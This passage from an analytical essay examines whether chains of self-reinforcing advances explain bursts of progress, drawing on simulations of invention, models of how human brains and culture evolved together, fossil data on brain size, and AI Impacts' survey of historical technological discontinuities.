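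Steel and colleagues compare their curve with the output of the world economy, which was nearly flat for most of the past two thousand years and has risen steeply since about 1850. They acknowledge that the same shape could appear if the rate of growth was low and then rose over a century or two because of mass production, transport and computing, but they reply that these advances also came from combining earlier ones. That may be true, but the shape is weak evidence for it because many kinds of feedback would produce the same curve, as Yudkowsky pointed out about other theories of growth.

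### Stepping stones

Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, simulated the invention of working devices, in this case logic circuits, which turn one row of zeros and ones into another. The program starts with a single part, a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only if both of its inputs are 1. At each step it wires together between 2 and 12 existing parts at random. It keeps the result if it comes closer than any earlier circuit to performing a function on a list of needs, or if it does the same job as an earlier circuit with fewer components. Later circuits can then use the new circuit as a part.

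Progress is slow at first and then comes in clusters. Once the program has found a circuit for OR, which outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, versions with three, four and five inputs soon follow. A few circuits are used as parts in many others, while most have few uses.

Arthur and Polak also tried removing a link from the chain. With a list of needs chosen to help with addition, the program found within 64,000 steps a circuit that adds two 8-digit binary numbers. More than 10^177,554 functions are possible with the same number of inputs and outputs, so random wiring would essentially never produce this one directly. The list included a full adder, which adds two binary digits and a digit carried over from the previous column. When Arthur and Polak removed it, the program failed to find even a 2-digit adder in a million steps.

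This kind of test takes away one stepping stone and keeps everything else the same, which historians can't do. It also shows that the stepping stone needn't be a finished invention. With the full adder on the list, the program occasionally found the 2-digit adder first, because circuits partway to a full adder were already useful for the 2-digit one. So the chain depended on a reason to keep partial solutions, much as debts gave people a reason to keep records.

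Of these models, this is the closest to Yudkowsky's idea of a cascade. The program can test only a limited number of circuits per step, so the clusters come from changes in which circuits are within reach. But Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs themselves, and chose functions that build on one another. When they replaced the intermediate needs with random functions of the same size, the program did worse. With a broad list instead of one focused on addition, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to find even a 4-digit adder. A cascade of this kind needs problems whose partial solutions are useful, and nobody knows how common those are outside the simulation.

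When a better circuit replaced an old one, parts used only in the old circuit also went out of use, and sometimes so did the parts of those parts. The number of circuits in use sometimes fell while the program's abilities were improving, so counting the tools people use can be a misleading way to measure progress.

Turning a solution into a standard part can slow invention down. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (Fink and Teimouri, 2019) illustrates this with three children who each scoop the same number of pieces out of a box of Lego. Eve has ordinary bricks. Frank has glued together pieces that often go together, such as wheels and axles. Grace has also glued together pieces that only occasionally go together, such as baseplates and doors. Frank can make the most toys and Grace the fewest, because many of her glued pieces belong to toys she can't finish.

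In their smallest worked example, a ready-made piece helps people who have few pieces but hinders those who already have most of them. The example uses the letters a, b, c and d, which make ten English words if letters can be used in any order and repeated. If "ad" becomes a fifth piece, the average number of words someone can make rises from 0.25 to 0.8 with one randomly drawn piece and from 1.33 to 2.1 with two, but falls from 4.25 to 4 with three.

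Fink and Teimouri then examined combinations of up to five components in real data. Turning a combination into a component helped for 44% of drug combinations in medical therapies, 3% of letter combinations in English words, and 0.015% of ingredient combinations in recipes. Between 97% and 99% of the helpful combinations were complete words, recipes or therapies. Adding 20 well-chosen pairs, one after another, multiplied the number of things one could make by 2 to 28.

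Drug combinations are a better stand-in for inventions than words, since people don't coin words by picking letters at random. With either stand-in, the result is a useful correction to the models of Sood and Steel, in which each extra item can only speed up the process.

A cascade that spreads further doesn't always bring more progress. In the copying model of Vieira and colleagues, progress is the total gain from cascades divided by the number of agents, such as firms, that took part. A low cost of switching allows large cascades in which many agents gain very little. Suppose one cascade gives 500 firms a gain of 0.1 each, and another gives 10 firms a gain of 2 each. The large cascade adds more in total, 50 against 20, but the small one counts as more progress because it adds twenty times as much per firm.

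In this model, progress per participant peaks when the cost of switching is moderate. Even at the best cost for each network, agents with about four contacts did worse than agents with fewer or more. These results depend heavily on the measure, and ranking the same cascades by total progress might give a different order.

### Which assumptions produce the burst

A short burst needs only a rare opening advance and quick follow-ups. It can happen even if the chain dies out immediately, as it does with Kolodny's toolkits. A burst keeps growing only if the multiplication factor rises above 1 and stays above it, and the growth keeps getting steeper only if the factor continues to rise.

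If m is fixed, a chain's average growth never suddenly speeds up. Above the critical point, the chain grows exponentially on average, by a constant percentage per generation. In the pile, k changed because people added layers and pulled out a rod. In the models of Sood and Steel, the factor rises by itself, because every invention adds to the stock that later ones can draw on.

That only works if combinations stay useful. Sood and colleagues assume that a given pair of inventions is as likely to produce something when there are a thousand inventions as when there are ten. Suppose instead that the chance is inversely proportional to the number of inventions, so that p = c/N for some constant c. The multiplication factor, m, is then c/N × N = c, whatever N is, so there is no explosion. If the chance falls any faster than that, m falls as inventions accumulate. Whether m rises therefore depends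 on how quickly the chance falls, and both models assume that rate rather than derive it.

The models that produce explosions also let the amount of testing grow without limit. A thousand items make nearly half a million pairs, and Steel's model assumes that all of them are investigated at once. If inventors can test only 100 combinations a year and 1% of them work, they will produce one new item a year, no matter how many combinations remain untested. To speed up, they need more inventors, faster tests or a better idea of what to try. Yudkowsky's cascade holds effort constant, so it needs a rising share of tests to succeed. In Arthur and Polak's simulation, that share can rise because each new part brings further circuits within reach.

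Easy gains can also run out. Kolodny's toolkits are finite, but new leaps keep arriving at the same rate per person forever, and in the models of Sood and Steel there is always more to find. Suppose a chain starts with m = 2 and m falls by a fifth with every generation. The expected generations contain 1, 2, 3.2, 4.1 and 4.2 advances and then shrink, for a total of about 22 advances. For the first few generations, this chain would be hard to distinguish from one that will run on.

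*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) builds this kind of exhaustion into a model of how people break records. Each new frontier opens a "runway" of small improvements, which come in clusters and eventually run out. If every attempt were independent, a thousand attempts would produce only about seven records. In the model, records accumulate faster than that, but still more slowly than attempts. The share of attempts that are small improvements hardly affects this pattern, as long as there are some.

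## Human intelligence: social life, language and culture feeding on one another

Apes that live in groups, including chimpanzees, need some idea of what the others are about to do. Yudkowsky's guess about human evolution starts with this ability. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* suggests that in the human line, getting better at modelling others led to better self-modelling. That supported recursion, in the linguistic sense of putting one thought inside another, as in "she thinks I know where the honey is". Recursion made language possible, and language led to politics, which gave an advantage to anyone who could outwit a rival. Eventually people came to prefer witty mates. Yudkowsky did not insist on this order, because fossils reveal little about what happened when, or why.

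The early steps make the next one possible, since a brain that can't nest thoughts can't produce nested sentences. The later steps make the next one more worthwhile. Politics, for example, raises the reward for being quick-witted, though it doesn't make anyone so. The cascade also becomes a cycle, because outwitting a rival requires a good idea of what the rival is thinking, so the last steps reward further improvement in the first.

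Many biologists have focused on the cycle because large brains use a lot of energy and make birth harder. Even so, brain volume roughly tripled in two million years, from 400–500 cubic centimetres in the australopiths, early relatives of humans, to 1,300–1,500 in Neanderthals and early modern humans. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, argue that growth with these drawbacks could hardly have continued for so long unless each increase promoted the next. The main theories differ on how it did so.

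### Outwitting, courting and copying

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis describes an arms race among animals that live in groups for protection against predators. Those that can predict, trick and manipulate the others get more food or better allies, and they leave more offspring. The next generation is therefore cleverer on average, and tricks that used to work no longer do. Because only relative cleverness counts, the pressure to become cleverer continues. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (Baimel, Juda and colleagues, 2021) mentions that this may have become a runaway process in humans, and not in other social animals, because human groups became dangerous predators of one another.

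The broader social brain hypothesis holds that big brains evolved to cope with life in large, complicated groups. A bigger brain can keep track of more relationships, which allows groups to grow and creates more relationships to track. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) complain in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* that the label covers several different mechanisms, including deception, coordination within a group, and competition between groups. Separating these mechanisms is useful because deceiving others and working with them may require different brains and affect how many children a person has in different ways.

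Sexual selection can also reinforce itself, a process called runaway selection. If some females prefer witty males, their children tend to inherit both the father's wit and the mother's preference. As wit spreads, the preference spreads with it, which makes wit an even greater advantage. Wit need not be useful for anything else. But the same process could have favoured red hair or loud singing, and in the standard model the direction depends on where the population happens to start. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, therefore object that runaway selection explains escalation but not why it favoured larger brains.

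In the cultural account, better brains help because an animal that learns well from others can pick up skills it would never have invented. Good learners also preserve inventions, because a skill outlives its inventor only if somebody copies it. The group's knowledge therefore grows, which makes learning from others more valuable and favours brains that are better at it. Eventually the group has cumulative culture, meaning knowledge built up over generations beyond what one individual could invent.

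These accounts overlap more than their names suggest. Markov and Markov summarise a well-known simulation of "Machiavellian intelligence" by Sergey Gavrilets and Aaron Vose. Males compete for mates, and very rarely one of them invents a trick that helps. Others can copy the trick if they have enough memory and learning ability, both of which reduce survival. For a long time nothing happens, because a good memory reduces survival and brings no benefit when there are no tricks to remember. Then the tricks start to accumulate, and memory, learning ability and the number of tricks all rise rapidly together. Although the tricks are Machiavellian, copying drives this rapid growth. Markov and Markov count the simulation as a cultural model, as do Baimel and colleagues.

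The theories also make similar predictions about which species should have large brains. Baimel and colleagues looked instead for a difference in how young children use their understanding of other minds. They showed 280 children in Vancouver, mostly aged 3 to 6, a game between two adults. One adult divided four stickers between two baskets, and the other chose a basket. Before dividing the stickers, the first adult did some pointless things, such as tapping each sticker twice and shuffling them around. The child then took the first adult's place for four rounds against the same opponent.

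In one version, the adult always divided the stickers evenly. This reveals nothing about the opponent's preferences, so a child trying to win should have played like the children who had not seen the adults' divisions, while a child trying to learn should have copied the even split. Across the experiment, children kept copying even when it left them with fewer stickers. Those who were better at understanding other minds copied fewer of the pointless actions, but they were no better at exploiting their opponent.

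This is decent evidence that children use their social intelligence to learn before they use it to compete, but weaker evidence about evolution. A three-year-old has good reason to assume that an adult demonstrating a game is teaching the rules, and an ability can develop early in childhood without having caused brains to grow two million years ago.

### What language adds

Language would strengthen all three loops. In the arms race it lets people lie, gossip and form alliances against somebody who is absent, which gives everyone far more to keep track of. In courtship it lets people show their mental abilities. In culture it makes teaching much easier, especially about things nobody can point to. In an experiment by Thomas Morgan and colleagues, which Markov and Markov cite, beginners were better at learning to make simple stone tools when somebody taught them, particularly in words.

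Nobody knows when language started, because speech leaves no fossils. One hypothesis in Ben-Dor and Barkai's survey is that a genetic change produced fully modern language only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. If so, fully modern language can't have driven the growth of human brains, which had already reached their full size by then. But all living populations have language, and their ancestors began to separate well over 100,000 years ago, which suggests that the capacity is at least that old. Simpler forms of speech could be much older, and the record is consistent with language being either an early link in the chain or a late result of it.

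### A simulated take-off

Muthukrishna and colleagues investigated when the cultural loop would start. They assumed that a larger brain is a burden on its owner but can hold more useful knowledge, and that this knowledge helps the owner survive or have more offspring. Their model works the same way whether the knowledge is about finding water or deceiving rivals.

The simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 individuals who have small brains, know nothing and learn by trial and error. Each individual inherits four traits from a single parent, with occasional mutations: brain size, a tendency to learn from others instead of by trial and error, a willingness to learn from adults other than the parent, and skill at picking out the adults who know most.

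Individuals first learn from their parent or alone. They then get another chance to learn, alone or from other adults, which represents a longer childhood. One in ten moves to a different group. Then some die, and the survivors reproduce.

An individual with brain size b and no knowledge has a b²/10,000 chance of dying before it can reproduce. That is 4% for a brain of size 20 and 36% for one of size 60. Knowledge reduces the risk, but nobody can know more than their brain will hold. Knowledge also allows a group to grow. If its members have average knowledge A, their surroundings can support

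10A + 10

individuals, so an increase in average knowledge from 1 to 5 raises the limit from 20 to 60. Each simulation ran for 200,000 generations, which corresponds to the five or six million years since the split from chimpanzees.

In the simulations that take off, brains at first grow because larger ones are better at trial and error. This creates knowledge worth copying, and individuals who copy can then gain knowledge more easily than those who work everything out for themselves. The extra knowledge supports larger groups, which contain more to learn, so copying becomes even more useful. Brains, groups and knowledge grow together, and a longer period of learning evolves. Muthukrishna and colleagues call this an "autocatalytic take-off", meaning one that drives its own growth. They count a species as having cumulative culture if an individual with an average brain would have less than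 a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average knowledge alone.

Most simulated species never get there. The most important condition is accurate copying. When everybody started with trial and error, copies had to be almost perfect. A simpler calculation shows why small losses matter so much. Suppose each generation passes on a share τ of what it knows and adds g units of new knowledge. The total then settles at

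g/(1 − τ)

which is the formula for the average length of a chain of advances, with τ in place of the multiplication factor. If people pass on 85% of what they know, the total is less than 7 times what one generation can add. At 95% it is 20 times as much, and at 99% it is 100 times.

The take-off was most likely when knowledgeable individuals had slightly more offspring than others. If knowledge made no difference to the number of offspring, selection was too weak to produce it. If knowledge made a large difference, populations quickly evolved big brains for trial and error, lost the variation from which copying could have evolved, and often went extinct. So in this model, cumulative culture is less likely to evolve when the cleverest few have most of the children, which is a difficulty for the versions of the arms-race and sexual-selection explanations that assume the most intense competition.

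The ancestors also have to be inventive enough to produce knowledge worth copying, but not so good at trial and error that they gain little from copying. And in their environment, knowledge has to bring enough benefit to sustain large brains. Muthukrishna and colleagues speculate that forests first allowed clever, large-brained apes to evolve, and that when the forest thinned into savannah, copying became a more efficient way than trial and error to acquire the knowledge such brains needed. They have not simulated that sequence.

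A species that lacks one of these conditions can't easily evolve it just because it would eventually be useful. The first animal to rely on copying lives among others who know very little, so it has little to copy. Muthukrishna and colleagues showed this in simulations that began with only copiers. Individuals who used trial and error soon took over, and copying returned only once they had built up some knowledge. Starting with copiers still helped, and copying accuracy above about 85% was then enough under a wide range of conditions. This may be why many animals copy one another a little but hardly any have cumulative culture.

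The demand for near-perfect copying is probably too strict. The rules put copiers at a disadvantage by design, since those unwilling to learn from outsiders miss the second round of learning. The simulated species also only partly resemble real ones. Among those that depend mainly on social learning, the correlation between brain size and group size is 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates. The correlation between brain size and the length of the juvenile period is only 0.17 in the simulation, compared with 0.61 in primates, although the simulated and real juvenile periods are not quite equivalent.

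### Cultural drive

Markov and Markov designed their own simulation before the other one was published. They call the process "cultural drive" and model separate skills instead of a total amount of knowledge. Some skills help an individual take a larger share of the group's food, others help the whole group hunt, and some are useless rituals. Every skill takes up memory, more memory requires a larger brain, and children with larger brains need more food to raise. Groups compete for a fixed supply of food.

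The simplest version has a single group of about 450 to 500 people. At first the average memory has room for about 0.3 units, while the average skill needs 1, so people forget what they invent. Eventually someone with an unusually good memory happens to invent an unusually simple and useful skill. A better memory is now an advantage, and brains and culture start to grow quickly, even though the rules and the rate of invention have not changed.

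The growth later slows. A large memory takes years to fill, and each addition to it brings less benefit than the last. Simple skills also spread more easily than complicated ones, since more people have enough memory for them. As the culture fills with small, efficient skills, big memories become less useful and brains shrink a little, while people's total competence keeps rising.

Which skills start the process depends on how strongly groups compete. Tricks for getting a larger share work best when groups compete little or not at all. Hunting skills start it only when groups compete strongly, because the hunter bears the burden of a larger brain while everybody shares the meat. When people can invent both kinds of skill, the process starts at every level of competition that Markov and Markov tried. On this evidence, the arms race and cooperation may have helped each other.

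The largest brains evolved when learning required a lot of brain capacity. In one set of simulations, a perfect ability to learn required 30 units of brain, although the whole brain had started at 20. In some of these simulations, the simulated people still evolved about 90% of that ability. It helped with complicated skills as much as with simple ones, so it didn't push the culture towards simplicity. Markov and Markov think human language is similar, because it demands a lot of the brain but conveys difficult ideas well. This is an analogy, since the simulations don't include language. Markov and Markov also found that skill at teaching spreads mostly through culture, because whoever learns to teach becomes better at passing on everything, including teaching.

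The two simulations imply different requirements for the loop. In Muthukrishna's, knowledge makes groups larger and people can choose whom to learn from. Markov and Markov left both out and still got a take-off, which they take as a sign that the result is robust. To some extent it is, but both teams assumed that knowledge is beneficial and that larger brains hold more of it, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute.

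Neither model contains a cascade in the full sense. One represents knowledge as a single number, and in the other no skill becomes part of a better skill, whereas real people combined points, shafts and glue to make spears. Markov and Markov blame the lack of such combinations for one clear mismatch with history. Their simulated culture develops more and more slowly, while real culture sped up. Kolodny's model of tool bursts has the opposite gap, since its inventions build on one another but its brains never change.

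### Fossils and stone tools

Brain volume is the best-documented part of this history because a skull preserves the size of the space inside it. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier studies covering 233 fossils. Grouped into 100,000-year intervals, the fossils show little change in brain size from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth until about 1.5 million years ago, another long pause until about 0.7 million, and then growth until near the end of the last ice age. Brains have shrunk slightly since. The dates are approximate, and some of the phases overlap by several hundred thousand years, depending on where you start measuring.

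The pattern also depends on the timescale. When Gingerich analysed the fossils without grouping them, brain size looked more stable than a random walk, because differences between individual skulls obscured the trend. Fitting a straight line to the whole period gives steady growth instead.

Average brain size can increase because brains grow within a species or because large-brained species replace small-brained ones. Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years* quotes a comparison with a football coach, who can build a bigger team by sending the players to the gym or recruiting bigger ones. In *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018) attribute most of the increase to growth within lineages, which accounts for 64% or 88% of the trend, depending on how many species one recognises. They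 also warn that the smooth trends within lineages may consist of short bursts and pauses that the fossils are too sparse to show.

In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion from 285 skulls. Allowing for body size, later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier ones, and the increase was faster in more recent species. They regard this as evidence against long periods of stability broken by rapid change. Their findings may still be compatible with Gingerich's pauses, because a line fitted through a long-lived species can slope upwards even if most of the growth happened at one end.

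A self-reinforcing loop should speed up, so the acceleration is some evidence for one. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, also found that accelerating growth fitted the fossils better than steady growth did. But acceleration doesn't show which loop was responsible, or whether a growing outside pressure caused it instead.

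Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, doubt that social life caused brain growth at all. They describe the growth as highly irregular and argue that it happened independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*, the human genus. Parallel growth makes a lucky accident in one lineage a less likely explanation, but it can fit a feedback loop if the lineages inherited the conditions for starting one from a common ancestor. Irregular growth is not a serious problem for that explanation either, because in the simulations a loop can take a long time to start and can run into limits later.

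Tools tell a different story from skulls. Ben-Dor and Barkai have brought together several measures that changed at different times:

| What changed | When |
|---|---|
| Stone toolmaking | Began by 3.3 million years ago, when brains were still the size of an ape's |
| Brain volume | Grew from about 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago, and again from about 0.7 million |
| Cutting edge obtained from a given weight of stone | Rose sharply from the early tools to those of the Middle Palaeolithic, then levelled off |
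| Number of steps in making a tool | Stayed nearly flat until about 600,000 years ago, then rose |
| Greatest distance over which people moved stone | Rose about a hundredfold, to several hundred kilometres by the peak of the last ice age |
| Size of stone blades | Fell over the last few hundred thousand years |

Tools therefore became little more complicated to make during the first burst of brain growth. If culture caused that growth, it must have consisted largely of other skills, such as knowing what to eat, working wood or getting along with people. These would leave little trace, which makes the idea plausible but hard to refute. The second burst fits the cultural explanation better, because it began at roughly the same time as tools became more complex.

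Markov and Markov suggest that we should expect the mismatch. In their simulation, a crude culture of a few hard-to-learn skills makes brains grow fastest, and the culture becomes sophisticated after brains have stopped growing. This matches the actual order of events, but they noticed the match after running the simulation, so it was not a prediction.

Other traits are even harder to fit into a sequence. Teeth shrank, but not in step with the growth of brains. Only a handful of fossils show how quickly children grew up, and there is no accepted way to measure cooperation. Modelling others, politics and wit have left no datable evidence.

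### Problems that grow as a species solves them

Even with better dates, an explanation would have to account for how long the growth lasted. Ben-Dor and Barkai point out that many theories of human evolution explain what started a change but not what kept it going. Suppose grassland replaces forest, and this favours an ape that walks upright. Once the ape has adapted, selection keeps its new body stable. Ben-Dor and Barkai call a one-off change like this a threshold, which is different from a threshold effect.

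They call the alternative a gradient, a problem that keeps getting harder, typically because the species responds to it. In the arms race, outwitting rivals leaves the next generation with cleverer rivals, and in the cultural loop, adding to what the group knows leaves it with more to learn. If the problem stayed equally hard, brains would stop evolving to be larger once the drawbacks of a larger brain outweighed the benefits.

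Yudkowsky's chain falls somewhere between the two. It presents a new problem at each step, and Ben-Dor and Barkai note that any such series has to explain why all the changes pushed in the same direction. A cascade would explain this if each step caused the next, but without evidence for those links, the chain is a series of coincidences.

Ben-Dor and Barkai think that the social and cultural theories describe gradients but leave important questions open. Knowledge accumulates only while people gain it faster than they lose it, which depends on large, well-connected populations. Nothing in the loop guarantees that such populations would last for two million years. Researchers also tend to infer the cause from its supposed effect, for instance when they use the brain size of extinct hominins to estimate how large their groups were. And the theories don't identify the food that supplied the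 energy for the extra brain tissue. So Ben-Dor and Barkai think culture amplified the change but didn't give it a direction.

The first criticism is too strong when applied to Muthukrishna's model, in which knowledge allows groups to grow and so partly creates the population that the loop needs. The criticism about food is harder to answer, because the model includes a benefit from knowledge but does not show that people two million years ago could have got enough extra food that way.

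Ben-Dor and Barkai themselves propose hunting as the driver. In their account, early humans preferred the largest animals, which breed slowly and therefore became scarce. Their descendants had to hunt smaller, faster and leaner prey, which took better weapons, more cooperation and more intelligence. This made them better hunters, so the remaining large animals became scarcer still. The loop ran in one direction because people killed large animals faster than the animals could breed. Researchers can also measure its cause, the decline of large animals, from animal bones without looking at human brains.

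The theory does best on their five criteria, meeting four in full and one in part, but they wrote the criteria and assumed that human hunting was a main reason prey became smaller. Its predictions are more useful. In any region with good records, prey should shrink before tools change, and tools should stop changing when prey stops shrinking. Evidence that tools changed first would count strongly against the theory. A hunting loop could have operated alongside a cultural one, since people would have needed to learn the new methods from somebody.

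### How sudden it was, and which links have evidence

Brain growth was slow by evolutionary standards. Over Gingerich's whole period, volume rose by an average of about 50% per million years. For a brain of 1,000 cubic centimetres, that is about a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation. Gingerich estimates that the typical change between generations, up or down, was more than a thousand times the long-term average rate and about the same as biologists measure in living species. If all those changes had gone in the same direction, the entire increase would have taken fewer than 90 generations, or a little over 2,000 years. No real population could have kept that up, but the calculation shows how much room there was for faster evolution. *Evolving a Field* (2026) also questions the common intuition that human brains evolved unusually fast.

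In the human line, the growth kept its direction, with long pauses, for about two million years, which is unusually long. Ben-Dor and Barkai cite a survey of 251 fossil trends in which only 5% were best described as sustained change in one direction, or 13% with more sensitive methods. Such episodes are usually too short for fossils to capture. Yet two million years is only a three-hundredth of the time that animals have had brains, so the growth would look like a jump on a chart of the whole period.

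Measures of what people could do show a more abrupt change. The number of steps in making a tool hardly changed for well over two million years and then rose within the last 600,000. Farming and cities came much later, after brains had stopped growing, so larger brains were not the immediate cause of the changes of the last 10,000 years. Ideas can also build on one another much faster than genes can, partly because, as Yudkowsky noted, people deliberately look for further ideas close to a good one.

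The link with the best evidence runs from culture to genes. Adults in populations with a long history of dairy farming often carry gene variants that let them digest milk, and Whitehead, Laland and colleagues (2019) consider this connection well established in *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals*. They describe something similar in killer whales. Some populations traditionally hunt fish and others hunt mammals, and their genes for digestion differ in ways that seem to suit their diets. Learned behaviour can therefore change which genes natural selection favours, although these examples involve digestion rather than the brain.

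Some evidence suggests that culture favours larger brains. Across 184 primate species, those with more reports of social learning tend to have larger brains and longer reproductive lives. Sumatran orangutans have more traditions than Bornean ones, have brains reported to be 2–10% larger, and do better on cognitive tests in captivity. But Whitehead and colleagues call the measures of social learning crude, and we can't tell from a correlation whether culture enlarged the brains, large brains produced the culture, or both, as would be the case if the two reinforce each other.

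The case for outwitting is weaker. Its supporters have workable models, but nobody has found an archaeological measure of how much people schemed. Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner's model of the brain's energy budget also gives it little support. Muthukrishna and colleagues report that brains like ours evolve in that model when about 60% of the challenges come from the environment, 30% require cooperation and 10% come from competition between groups, with little competition between individuals.

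There is no comparable evidence for the first steps of Yudkowsky's chain, from modelling others through self-modelling and recursion to language. Those steps are plausible and could have happened in that order. But language could also have grown out of teaching, and people who already talked could have become better at thinking about themselves.

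## How often technology has jumped, and whether chains were the cause

Technology has left better records than human evolution has. Historians often know when somebody built a record-breaking ship or bridge and how big it was, so researchers can count the jumps and ask what caused them.

To count jumps, researchers at AI Impacts started with inventions that seemed likely to have caused them, including some the public suggested for a bounty, and then looked for metrics with enough historical data. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. Because they looked where jumps seemed likely, their figures are at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in technology generally.

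Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a hundred years or more. Many of these are doubtful because the earlier trend was short or noisy. Only 12 trends, or 32%, had a large discontinuity that the researchers also judged to be robust. In an average trend, 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities, but they made up 14% of the total progress. Ten events produced all of them:

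| Event | Year | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
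| Paris Gun | 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

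Four of the ten jumps come from three metrics of speed across the Atlantic, so the count depends a good deal on which metrics the researchers picked. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that large jumps were more common than the team had thought, "though still not that common".

Some famous inventions are missing from the list. Penicillin caused no visible jump in American syphilis deaths. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in labelling photographs, contained a discontinuity of even ten years. The photograph trend is very short, however, with only two years of data before AlexNet, the neural network that made a celebrated advance in 2012.

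### What caused the jumps

Before 1945, explosives had taken about a thousand years to improve from half the strength of TNT per kilogram to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT per kilogram. Grace lists several factors that may have contributed, including a new source of energy, a budget of about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, a late realisation that such a bomb was possible, and the need for a critical mass. The energy source probably explains most of the size of the jump, because an atomic nucleus stores far more energy than the chemical bonds in TNT. The critical mass, a threshold like the one in Fermi's pile, helps explain why there was no weak early version.

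A chain of discoveries did lead to the atomic bomb. The discovery of the neutron made it possible to discover fission, which made Fermi's pile possible. But this chain doesn't explain why the last step was so large. Effort also rose enormously during the war, whereas in Yudkowsky's cascade it stays constant.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a threshold effect. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, which was about the record speed for ocean liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the crossing is at least 1,600 miles, and early planes flew hundreds of feet. Planes got faster for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic record. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best liner.

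A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first one to do so was bound to beat aeroplanes by a huge margin, unless planes had already become that fast. Grace points out that anyone tracking the speed of rockets separately could have forecast this jump in speed.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, come closest to a cascade. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvins (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found a material that superconducted at around that limit, which was surprising mainly because it was a ceramic. The discovery made it worthwhile to test similar materials. The following year one of them, YBa2Cu3O7, worked at over 90 kelvins, and by 1988 the record was about 125. The record's rate of increase went from 0.41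 kelvins a year to 5.7.

The 1986 discovery was also something of an insight, since knowing that one family of materials could do this made a range of other discoveries easier. The pattern is much like Kolodny's toolkits, with a rare first advance and quick follow-ups. But some of the follow-ups came because many more physicists joined the search, not because the opportunities were better.

Two of the ten jumps are obviously connected, because the *Great Eastern* laid the second telegraph cable. Grace considered whether one had caused the other and thought it implausible. Other ships had laid the first cable, which worked for about a month, so a giant ship can't have been strictly necessary. The ship's size, like the Paris Gun's range, seems to have been so extreme mainly because somebody wanted it to be. The German army used the gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and may have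 been able to build one for some time before it saw a reason to.

So chains explain few of the ten discontinuities. But AI Impacts' method would miss many cascades, because it measures each new record separately. Suppose a field that has made one modest advance every five years makes twenty in the next five. Together they would add a century of progress at the old rate, but none of them need count as a discontinuity. The cascade would appear as a change in the rate of progress.

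Grace counted 15 trends with at least one fairly sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. We would expect this pattern if a new kind of technology opened the way to further improvements. We would also expect it if a technology that had been improving quickly all along overtook a slower one, as planes overtook ships, so a change of rate is only weak evidence of a cascade.

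Fast progress does not always last, either. The Egyptians went from the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser to a 146.5-metre pyramid within about a century, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### From printed books to printed advertisements

In *Complexity and Innovation Dynamics*, Lane distinguishes inventions that do an existing job better, faster or more cheaply from those that do a new kind of job. Lane argues that cascades depend on the second kind to keep going, because people who use a new thing discover purposes that its designers never thought of.

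His example begins with Johann Fust and Peter Schoeffer, who ran the first printing firm, in Mainz, with technology that Johannes Gutenberg had developed. Printing was at first just a cheaper way to copy manuscripts. Copyists had usually worked to order, so they knew the buyer from the start. Fust and Schoeffer also had a big client, the archdiocese of Mainz, but they realised that they could probably sell extra copies of its books to other people, and they hired travelling representatives to find these buyers. The representatives had to let each town know that they had arrived and what they were selling, and the firm realised that it could print advertisements for them. In its oldest surviving advertisement, from 1469, the firm listed the books for sale and pointed out that they were printed in the same type as the advertisement. It left a space where the representative could write in the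 name of the inn.

Lane divides this into five stages. People design a new artefact (the printed book), reorganise to spread it (the representatives), and start dealing with one another in new ways (the visits to towns). Somebody then notices a new use for what they have (printing as publicity) and designs an artefact for that use (the advertisement). The fifth stage is also the first of the next round. Printing made advertisements possible, and a stock of unsold books made them worthwhile.

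This link is well documented, and Lane's attention to organisation is useful because a list of inventions would leave out the travelling salesmen. But he explicitly gives up on prediction and asks instead that a theory help people tell convincing stories about past innovations, which leaves his own theory open to the criticism that it relies on hindsight. The idea has also spread slowly. *Relating business model innovations and innovation cascades*, which applies it to biotechnology, suggests this was because Lane published mostly in working papers, book chapters and conference proceedings.

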